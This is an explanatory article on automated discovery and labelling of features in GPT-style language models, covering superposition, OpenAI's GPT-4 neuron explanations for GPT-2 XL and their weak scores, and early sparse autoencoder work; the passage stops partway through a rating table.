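# Automated discovery and labelling of interpretable features in GPT-style language models

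## Neurons, features and the task to be automated

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. One branch of it, the automated discovery and labelling of features, deals with large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design a training process that gives such a model its abilities by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never know what mechanisms the weights implement. Researchers in this branch look inside a trained model for units that correspond to something a person would recognise, such as a topic, a grammatical form or a famous name. Since 2023 they have automated more and more of the searching and describing, often by using language models.

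### Inside a transformer

GPT-style models are transformers, a type of neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the sum into a score for every possible next token. The numbers the model computes at a given point in the network for a given token are its activations.

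A layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately, and its hidden units are the neurons.

In the older design a neuron has two weight vectors, each as long as the residual stream. The model takes the dot product of the residual stream *x* with the neuron's input vector, which comes out large when *x* points in roughly that direction. A function such as ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The number that remains is the neuron's activation, and it scales the output vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream:

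ReLU(w_in · x) × w_out

Llama, Gemma, OLMo and most other recent models use a gated neuron, which has a third weight vector. In the common SwiGLU form, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set it out, the neuron adds

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Swish is close to ReLU but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so a gated neuron can fire in either direction. If the gate product is 2 and the input product is −3, the activation is about −5.3, and the model subtracts 5.3 copies of the output vector. If the gate product is −2 and the input product is −3, the two negatives give a weak positive activation of about 0.7. The output vector never changes, so everything a neuron contributes lies along one fixed line.

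In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and sorted each neuron's activations by the signs of the two products. One neuron in the last layer has an output vector that closely matches the word "again". In 67.7% of its activations, the gate was positive and the input negative, even though its gate and input vectors are similar, which would suggest that the products usually share a sign and the activation is mostly positive. The strongest of these activations usually came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The connection with "again" was clear only in the 17.34% of activations where both products were negative, often on the token "once". A tool that listed only the largest positive and negative activations would not have shown this connection.

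### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the text that the model represents internally. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition: Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, weighed three and committed themselves to none. What they did adopt was the working assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The classic illustration comes from word vectors, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". On this view an activation vector is a weighted sum,

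x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

in which each W is the direction of one feature and each x is the strength with which that feature is present.

This linear representation hypothesis concerns how features combine once the model has computed them. It leaves open how the model computes them, and Elhage and colleagues took it as almost certain that features are nonlinear functions of the input. The hypothesis also does not require every feature to be a single direction, although their original wording suggested that it did. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, separated the single-direction claim from the one he thought worth defending, that features combine by addition and that a feature's intensity corresponds to scaling. A feature with several dimensions can satisfy both conditions. The days of the week might form such a feature, if a model placed midnight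 on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday.

One reason to look for features in neurons first is that the MLP's activation function works on each neuron separately. This singles out the neurons as axes and may encourage features to line up with them, but does not guarantee it. The residual stream has no special axes, because one could rotate it and undo the rotation in the weights that use it without changing the model's outputs.

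### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons often seem not to correspond to single features. A monosemantic neuron responds to one thing, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The most famous polysemantic neuron, which Nick Cammarata discusses at length in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, belonged to an image model and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elhage and colleagues thought that neurons that cleanly match one feature were rare in large language models. Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends partly on what one counts as a single thing. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) caution in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that responses that look unrelated may share a regularity, which becomes apparent once one understands the computation they support.

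The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, three arrows of length 1, drawn from one point in a plane and spaced 120 degrees apart, can represent features A, B and C. A plane has room for only two mutually perpendicular arrows, so the three features interfere with one another. To read a feature back, we take the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow and replace a negative result with zero.

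Suppose only A is present, at strength 1. Reading along A gives 1. Reading along B or C gives −½, the cosine of 120 degrees, which the zeroing step sets to 0, so the recovery is perfect. If B is also present at strength 1, the readings along A and B are each ½, half of what they should be. If B's strength is only 0.4, the reading along A is 0.8 and the reading along B is −0.1, which is also set to 0, so B is lost. If all three are present at full strength, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0. The scheme works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

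Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such an arrangement. They generated artificial inputs of *n* features, each zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A tiny network compressed the *n* numbers into *m* dimensions and then reconstructed them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), with larger penalties for errors on more important features. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became sparser, it began to store more than five, at first by placing two features in exactly opposite directions and later in more elaborate shapes. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which reuses this toy model, notes that the directions form regular polygons for some sizes. The mathematical part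 of *Toy Models of Superposition* gives the reason the drawing suggests, which is that the ReLU prevents negative interference from causing errors when only one feature is active.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions could in principle hold many more features than that. This does not show that trained language models represent features this way, and Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far their results generalise. Polysemantic neurons do not settle the question either, because a model with fewer features than neurons could still place them along directions that cut across the neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several features, but a simple rotation would separate them all, which is impossible under superposition. In 2026 Cammarata argued that the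 field had misread its main evidence, and Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, took the view that superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. By then much of the field had spent three years on sparse autoencoders, small networks meant to separate overlapping features.

### Proposing, labelling and testing

Whatever the units are, the work on them has the same three steps, which Sharkey and colleagues compare to taking apart an engine. The first step is to propose units, which can be neurons or directions that an algorithm has learned. The second is to label each unit with a description, in ordinary words, of what it responds to or does. The third is to test the label. A label may fail because the description is wrong or because the proposed unit was not a sensible part of the model.

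Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, starting from a list of concepts and searching the model for each. This takes less work when the concept is known beforehand, but it can find only what somebody thought to look for. Models do not always use the concepts a person would expect. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers understood only afterwards.

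A label can describe two quite different things. Most labels are input-centred: one runs the model over a large body of text, collects the passages on which the unit fires most strongly, and states what they have in common. An output-centred label states what the unit's firing does to the model's predictions. The two can come apart completely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards "John" in two unrelated settings, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. Seen from its inputs the neuron looks polysemantic, and the existing automated description of when it fires does not mention John. Seen from its output it does one thing. (It also fires negatively in these cases, so what it contributes is the reverse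 of its output vector.)

Collecting passages shows only what a neuron's activity correlates with. A neuron that fires on French text might help the model write French, or the rest of the network might not use its output. Researchers test for a causal effect by ablation or steering. In ablation, they remove a unit's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and measure how the output changes. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations and observe how the model's behaviour changes. A neuron's output vector can be used as that direction, so Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

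Interventions also need careful interpretation. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website from October 2026, steered Qwen3-8B with each of its neurons in turn, up and then down, and asked it "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies (about 4%), the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. With one layer 7 neuron steered up, it said it was a smallpox virus. But the steering vectors were 0.5 to 1.25 times as long as a typical residual-stream vector. Such results show how the model behaves under strong steering, but they are weak evidence of what the neuron does in ordinary text.

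Even a gentle edit with the predicted effect can mislead researchers about how the model normally works. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe a case from Makelov and colleagues. The edited direction combined two components: one tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed the signal from the first to the second and changed the model's answer through a route that the model had not been using. Ablation can have the opposite problem and miss a path that the model does use, because removing one of two parallel paths that compute the same thing may change nothing.

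### Four kinds of success

Based on such cases, Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four things a method may achieve. Suppose someone finds a unit associated with positive sentiment. The unit may match a variable that really exists in the model. Its label may predict when it fires. It may be what the model uses to detect sentiment. And it may be useful, for instance for making the model's replies more cheerful. None of these guarantees the others, and each needs its own evidence.

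| Kind of success | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the model's real structure | The units together reproduce the activations well | The units match a known answer, which synthetic data can supply |
| Labels that predict | The label fits a selection of passages on which the unit fires | The label predicts firing on unseen text, including near misses, and tells the unit apart from similar ones |
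| Faithful description of the computation | The unit is active when the behaviour occurs | Controlled interventions have the predicted effect, and tests rule out other pathways |
| Usefulness for a task | A few chosen examples work | The method beats simpler ones that have the same information, with side effects measured |

The first row is the hardest to fill for a real language model, because nobody has a list of its true features to compare with. Usefulness is easier to measure but depends on the task. For example, some researchers remove the components that encode a text's language to improve search across languages, while others strengthen such components to make a model answer in a chosen language.

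### The number of units

Researchers used to do all of this by reading. For a careful reading of one neuron, the GLUScope website shows 256 passages, 16 for each of four quantities under each of four sign combinations. Gerstner and Schütze publish pages for only a few selected neurons, since no person could look at every neuron in a model.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gives figures for Google's Gemma 3 family that imply the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, has about 37,000 neurons and the largest, with 27 billion, has about 1.33 million. At five minutes per neuron and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about a year and a half to label the neurons in the smallest model and 55 years for the largest. Sparse autoencoders add to the number of units to label, because they usually learn more units than the layer under study has dimensions.

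## 2023: a language model labels another model's neurons

In May 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, along with a label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all. GPT-4 wrote the labels and tested them. In an announcement with the same title, OpenAI described the work as part of a plan to automate alignment research. The company wanted eventually to interpret its largest models to detect safety problems before and after release.

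### Explain, simulate, compare

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The team first ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token passages from its training data and recorded how strongly every neuron fired on every token. For each neuron, they took the five passages with the highest single activations. GPT-4, as the explainer, received these passages as lists of tokens with their activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), reproduces one case in which GPT-4 labelled a fifth-layer neuron as responding to citations, and the neuron fired on a reference to the Testament of Moses.

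The team settled on five passages by experiment. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), who reused the data in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, report that using more passages did not noticeably raise the scores and that including weaker activations lowered them.

In the second step, GPT-4 receives the label and a passage, but not the activations. It predicts, token by token, how strongly a neuron that fits the label would fire. Bills and colleagues call the model in this role the simulator and use its predictions to judge the label.

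The third step compares the predictions with the real activations by computing their correlation. Suppose the neuron's real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulated ones are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both lists have a mean of 2. Subtracting it leaves −2, −2, 6, −2, 0 and −2, −2, 8, −2, −2. We multiply these pair by pair, add up the products and divide by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

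60 / √(48 × 80) ≈ 0.97

The score is close to perfect even though the label doesn't account for the neuron's weaker response. A false alarm lowers the score more. If the simulator had also predicted 10 on the second token, the score would have dropped to about 0.53. But a false alarm can show up only in a passage that contains a word the label wrongly covers.

This makes the choice of test passages important. Most neurons fire rarely, so a handful of random passages may contain no firing. The team therefore also computed a "top-and-random" score. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes this score as using ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five random ones.

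Correlation does not show whether the errors in a label matter to the model. For this the team had a second measure, ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) set out in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes. One replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones, lets GPT-2 XL continue, and measures how far its next-token probabilities move. One then does the same with the neuron fixed at its average activation. The score is

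1 − (average shift with simulated activations) / (average shift with the mean activation)

A score of 1 means the simulated activations leave the model's output unchanged, and 0 means they do no better than the neuron's average activation. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly relied on correlation after finding it a reasonable proxy. They also checked that people preferred the labels with higher scores, in case GPT-4 was writing labels that helped the simulator but meant little to humans.

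### Most labels scored poorly

Pichat and colleagues give the average score as about 0.15. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and that most of these were not very interesting. Huang and colleagues count about 1,700, still below 0.6% of the total. In 2026 Cammarata, who had started the project, put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the team's most generous measure.

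Scores were lower in later layers, and Lee and colleagues found that most of the thousand best-scoring neurons were in the early layers. Scores also fell steeply as the subject model grew. OpenAI suggested that the two trends might be connected, since larger models have more later layers, whose neurons are hard to explain. The decline with model size was a problem because the method was meant to interpret models much larger than GPT-2 XL.

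Scores rose slowly as the explainer became more capable. A more capable simulator also raised them, but even GPT-4 simulated neurons less well than people did. Scores also improved when GPT-4 revised its labels. It proposed possible counterexamples to a label, received the neuron's activations on them, and rewrote the label. Training the subject model with a different activation function also made its neurons easier to label, but this does not help with a model that already exists.

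Human contractors wrote labels for comparison. Their labels scored higher than GPT-4's, but these scores were also low in absolute terms. GPT-4's labels were often too broad, naming a general category when the neuron responded to something narrower.

Some of the neurons were nevertheless quite specific. Pichat and colleagues list one that fired on "had" only in contexts where things could have been different, and one that fired on "together" only after "get". Another responded to a break in a pattern, such as the 5 in 1, 2, 3, 5. Others fired on any word likely to be followed by "from". An explainer that considers only what the highlighted tokens have in common could easily miss the connection to "from".

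OpenAI acknowledged the related limit that all the labels are input-centred, meaning they describe what makes a neuron fire and not what effect its firing has. A neuron that fires on full stops might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences, and it would get the same label in either case.

### The interpretability illusion

Researchers already had reason to distrust top examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences by how strongly they activated individual neurons in BERT, an earlier Google language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from any one dataset would have supported a confident label, but the label would have been different for each dataset. On the website Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, they began with dates and described events such as a ramming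 in the Battle of Britain. In novels, they described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of things.

To see how common this was, two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but only 14% of the random sets. The rate for directions chosen at random was 82%, about the same as for neurons. Across four text collections, each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns.

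Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the text collections, which are so distinctive that a simple classifier could use BERT's activations to tell them apart. It also arises because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will tend to resemble one another, even if the direction represents nothing in the model. Annotators' mistakes may also have contributed.

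The result applies only in part to GPT-2 XL. Bolukbasi and colleagues used "neuron" to mean one of the 768 coordinates of BERT's final output vector, not a hidden unit of an MLP. There is less reason to expect such coordinates to correspond to features, so it is not very surprising that random directions looked just as good. Bills and colleagues also drew their passages from a broad training set and tested each label on further text. But half the passages in a top-and-random test again come from the top of the activation range, where a misleading pattern is most likely to recur.

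A user study by Lee and colleagues suggests that people are still easily convinced by such patterns. Five of the authors rated labels from 1 to 5 while looking at the neurons' activations, without knowing which prompt had produced each label. They gave GPT-4's labels about 4.4 on average. The simulation score for neurons selected in the same way was only about 0.23, although the simulator was GPT-3.5, a weaker model.

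### Two kinds of error

Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels drawn at random from the highest-scoring ones, those with a score of at least 0.8. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the label covers and on nothing else. To check the first part, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases covered by the label and put them into sentences, then looked at whether the neuron fired. To check the second, they searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered them.

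On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the strings that its label covered (the precision), and the label covered 50% of the strings on which the neuron fired (the recall). The harmonic mean of the two, or F1, was 0.56. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The labels were still much better than chance, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of zero.

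Huang and colleagues use an invented example to show how a label can have a high score but low precision. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong for half of what it covers, but the score will reflect this only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, then about 99.5% of the time none of the five will, and the faulty label can score perfectly.

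The low recall is easier to defend than the precision. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had said only that labels scoring 0.8 or more account for most of a neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. Some of the firings that the labels missed may have been weak ones outside that claim. This defence does not work for precision, because the low threshold made it easier for a neuron to count as firing, and the neurons still did not fire on more than a third of the strings that the labels covered.

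Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons carry the concepts in their labels through to the model's output. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the value it takes for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The actual tasks included converting units, changing the tense of verbs and naming capital cities. For each concept, the researchers ranked a layer's neurons by how well GPT-4's labels tied them to it and swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on.

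On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their labels worked about as well as swapping neurons chosen at random. Choosing neurons by labels about numbers worked somewhat better, and choosing them directly for firing on the relevant words, without using labels, worked much better still. In the first layer, the best 20% of these directly chosen neurons accounted for 80% of the effect, but that is still more than a thousand neurons. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer.

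This is a demanding test, because a neuron can fail it even when its label is accurate. If a neuron fired equally on every year, the label "years" would be correct, but exchanging the neuron's value for 2023 with its value for 2000 would do nothing. The test's difficulty doesn't as easily explain why neurons chosen by their firing did better, because they faced the same test. The layer therefore contained better candidates than the ones chosen using GPT-4's labels.

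Huang and colleagues also doubted that ordinary language is precise enough to label neurons. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". For example, it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza.

### A weak labeller or the wrong unit

The low scores had two possible explanations. Most neurons may do something describable that GPT-4 failed to describe, or they may have no short description because individual neurons are the wrong unit to describe.

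There was evidence for the first reading, since people wrote better labels than GPT-4, revision helped, and stronger explainers did better. But Lee and colleagues then rewrote the explainer's prompt to show the passages as normal text, followed by a list of the tokens on which the neuron fired strongly. On random neurons, this raised the average score of GPT-3.5's labels from 0.096 to 0.125, while GPT-4's barely changed, from 0.121 to 0.124. Together with the low scores of the human labels, this suggested that better-written labels alone would not be enough to explain most neurons. Lee and colleagues attributed the low scores to both the neurons and the method.

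Bills and colleagues also tried labelling directions instead of single neurons. They started with a random direction in layer 10, which is a weighted combination of the layer's neurons, and had GPT-4 label it and simulate its activations. They then adjusted the direction so that its activations correlated better with the simulated ones, which they held fixed, and repeated the process with a new label. The final directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The procedure optimises the same score that it reports, which makes this comparison less decisive. The result shows that a layer contains directions that are easy to describe, but not that the model uses them.

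Superposition offered a reason why neurons would be hard to describe, and some neurons did respond to unrelated inputs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows one neuron that fires on six unrelated phrases, but also another that responds cleanly to French. In a summary quoted by TIME, Anthropic described neurons that might fire on semicolons in code, burritos and the Golden Gate Bridge.

The field largely took the second reading, and Cammarata and others did not seriously reopen the first until 2026. Researchers turned to learned features but kept the labelling procedure. OpenAI also made this turn, and its *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reported 16 million such features in GPT‑4. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) still treats explaining a unit from the passages that activate it most strongly, then testing the label on new text, as the standard method, although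 later researchers have replaced the token-by-token simulation with tests that need less computation.

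## 2023: sparse autoencoders learn features to replace neurons

If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, no list of its neurons can contain them all, and neither can any other set of perpendicular directions. The search has to allow more directions than dimensions, and this makes an activation ambiguous. Take the three arrows in a plane from the earlier example of superposition:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

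The three directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ add up to zero, so the activation (2, 0) equals 2d₁, but also 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃ and 12d₁ + 10d₂ + 10d₃. Even someone who knew the three directions could not work out from the activation alone which features were present. Sparse dictionary learning resolves this ambiguity by assuming that few features are present at a time, which favours 2d₁.

In autumn 2023, two studies applied this idea to language models using sparse autoencoders. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October.

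### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector *x* from one place in a language model, converts it into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list. Each number in the list is the activation of one latent. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the two halves are

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

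The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset from *x*, takes the dot product of the result with each latent's encoder vector, adds that latent's bias and applies ReLU. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has its own direction, a column of W_d, and these directions form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation, sums the results and adds the offset back.

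Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful algorithms for this problem but preferred the autoencoder, partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model cannot access. An SAE's encoder has the same form as the first half of an MLP layer, so its ability to separate features should be similar to the model's.

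Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared distance between *x* and its reconstruction makes the latents carry information about *x*. Without it, they could all stay at zero. The other term, the L1 penalty, is λ times the latents' total activation. Without the penalty, an SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions could reconstruct *x* perfectly without separating it into features, by using one latent for the positive values of each coordinate and another for the negative values. In the plane, 2d₁ and 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃ give the same reconstruction, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second.

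Training could shrink the penalty without making the latents any sparser. Doubling the length of a latent's decoder vector and halving its activation would leave the reconstruction unchanged but halve that latent's contribution to the penalty. Repeating this could make the penalty almost vanish. Cunningham and colleagues say they kept every decoder vector at length 1 to prevent this, and Bricken's team did the same.

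### Training one

To train the SAE, Bricken and colleagues ran their language model on 40 million passages, recorded the activations at 250 tokens from each, and shuffled them so that every batch mixed many different texts. The language model's weights stayed fixed throughout, and nobody specified what the latents should represent. For each batch of 8,192 activations, the SAE computed the latents, the reconstructions and the loss. An optimiser then changed the encoder, decoder and biases slightly to lower the loss, while keeping the decoder vectors at length 1. The team repeated this step a million times, using about 8 billion activations, each only once.

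Some latents stop firing during training, and ordinary training can't revive them because a latent that is zero on every input gets no gradient. At four points in the first 100,000 steps, the team looked for latents that hadn't fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They gave each one a new direction, copied from an activation that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. They made the new encoder vector short so that the revived latent would fire only weakly and not disturb the others.

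The researcher has to choose λ and the number of latents beforehand. An earlier report by the AI safety company Conjecture, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, explored these choices on artificial activations made from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions. An SAE recovered the known features over an almost tenfold range of λ. When λ was too low, the SAE reconstructed the activations well but learned the wrong directions. The results on a small language model, whose true features are unknown, looked different enough from the artificial ones that Conjecture called for more experiments before drawing conclusions.

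### Shrinkage and interference

Suppose an SAE has found the three directions in the plane exactly. Its encoder uses the same directions as its decoder, every latent has a bias of −0.2, and there is no offset.

For the activation (2, 0), in which only the first feature is present, the dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Adding the bias gives 1.8, −1.2 and −1.2, and ReLU leaves 1.8, 0 and 0. The decoder rebuilds (1.8, 0), so the squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. Only the correct latent is on, but its activation is too low, an effect called shrinkage.

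Shrinkage is a consequence of the loss, and more training will not remove it. If λ is 0.4, the loss here is 0.04 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.76. A perfect reconstruction would cost more, 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.80. In general, if a feature of strength *g* occurs alone and its latent has activation *a*, the loss is

(g − a)² + λa

which is lowest when a = g − λ/2. Every activation comes out too low by the same amount, and the SAE misses any feature weaker than λ/2 altogether.

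*Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, gives a version of this derivation and reports measurements on Pythia-70M, a small open language model. In five of the model's six layers, the rebuilt activations averaged 84% to 89% of the original length. Retraining the decoder without the penalty, while keeping the encoder fixed, undid about a quarter of the reconstructions' damage to the model's predictions. The derivation implies that a feature's frequency should not affect shrinkage, but in the experiment frequently firing latents needed larger corrections. Later designs changed the sparsity rule. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the decision to turn a latent on from the estimate of its strength, and TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of latents for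 each input.

Now suppose the first two features are both present at strength 1. Their sum is (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. Its dot products with the three directions are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after the bias and ReLU the latents are 0.3, 0.3 and 0. The decoder rebuilds a vector only 0.3 times as long as the original, with a squared error of 0.7² = 0.49. Each of the first two latents is 0.7 too low. The bias accounts for 0.2 of this and interference for the other 0.5, because each feature has a component of −0.5 along the other's direction.

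Setting the bias to zero would reduce the error in both cases, but a negative bias is useful when there are many directions. If another feature overlaps slightly with d₁ and produces a dot product of 0.1, a bias of −0.2 keeps the first latent off. Cunningham and colleagues found that their SAEs always learned negative biases.

Their SAEs used the same vectors for encoding and decoding, as in the example. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ, which gave the SAE another way to limit interference. When two latents had similar decoder vectors, their encoder vectors pointed further apart, which helped the SAE distinguish the two features.

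### Features in the residual stream

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia-70M, whose vectors have 512 numbers, and Pythia-410M, whose vectors have 1,024. A typical run used between 5 and 50 million activations and took less than an hour on one graphics processor. They labelled the latents by following OpenAI's procedure for neurons, including its top-and-random score, but used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 as the simulator.

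GPT-4's labels for the first five latents in one dictionary, for example, scored about 0.31 on average. It labelled one latent as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it, which scored 0.55, and another as responding to legal terms and court cases, which scored 0.19. A third label, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11.

For comparison, the team scored the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA looks for the directions along which activations vary most, and ICA looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. The latents scored far higher than all four in the early layers, but they were about level with ICA by layer 4 and had almost no advantage in the last layer. The team suggested that features in late layers may be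 more complex and easier to describe by their effect on the output, which the explainer did not see.

The comparison was slightly unfair, because a latent is off most of the time while a PCA direction is active on about half of all inputs. But the difference shrank only a little when the team limited the number of active PCA or ICA directions to the number of active latents.

These scores give only limited support to superposition, because dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. High scores therefore do not depend on finding more features than dimensions. Comparing latents with the residual stream's coordinates is also a weak substitute for comparing them with neurons, because the residual stream has no special axes. In the MLP layers, which do have neurons, many latents were easier to label than the neurons, but many others never fired. In one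 dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half fired often enough to label.

The study also tested whether the latents affect the model's behaviour. In sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". The researchers ran Pythia-410M on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", saved the latents' activations in one layer, and copied them into the original run a few at a time. They measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the "Vanessa" sentence. Editing latents got equally close with fewer components and smaller changes than editing PCA directions. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so sparsity helped isolate what the model used for this task.

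Individual latents could also be quite specific. One fired mostly on apostrophes, and removing its contribution mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" next, as in "let's". Other latents fired on the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't".

### A one-layer model in detail

Bricken and colleagues studied a much smaller model in much more depth. It had one layer with 512 neurons, and they trained it on 100 billion tokens. They chose one layer because each neuron or latent then has an almost linear effect on the next-token scores, which they could compute directly. They trained SAEs on the neurons' activations with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and focused on one with 4,096. Their analysis excluded 168 of these latents that never fired and another 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million.

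They had first considered training language models whose neurons fire rarely, so that features would not need to overlap. This did not make the neurons monosemantic. They explain why with an example of four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition.

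Latent 3450 fires mainly on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires. The Arabic share rises from 25% at the lowest activations to 98% at the highest. The latent does not fire on some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", which activates a different latent.

To test the latent's effect, the researchers subtracted its contribution from the activation and left the rest unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. The model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also held the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, and the model generated text that matched the label.

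No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, as the latent does. The team searched for neurons with Arabic among their 20 most strongly activating passages and found only one, which had a single Arabic passage. The latent's direction is spread over many neurons, 27 of which have a coefficient of at least 0.1. The neuron whose activity correlates most strongly with the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone who studied the model neuron by neuron would not have discovered that it represents Arabic script separately.

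The Arabic latent was one of a few that the researchers had picked because they were easy to test. To find out how typical it was, one of the authors rated a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The scale ran to 14 points:

| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit with the tokens on which the unit fires | 0–5 |
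| Fit with the tokens the unit makes more likely | 0–3 |
| Specificity of the interpretation | 0–3 |

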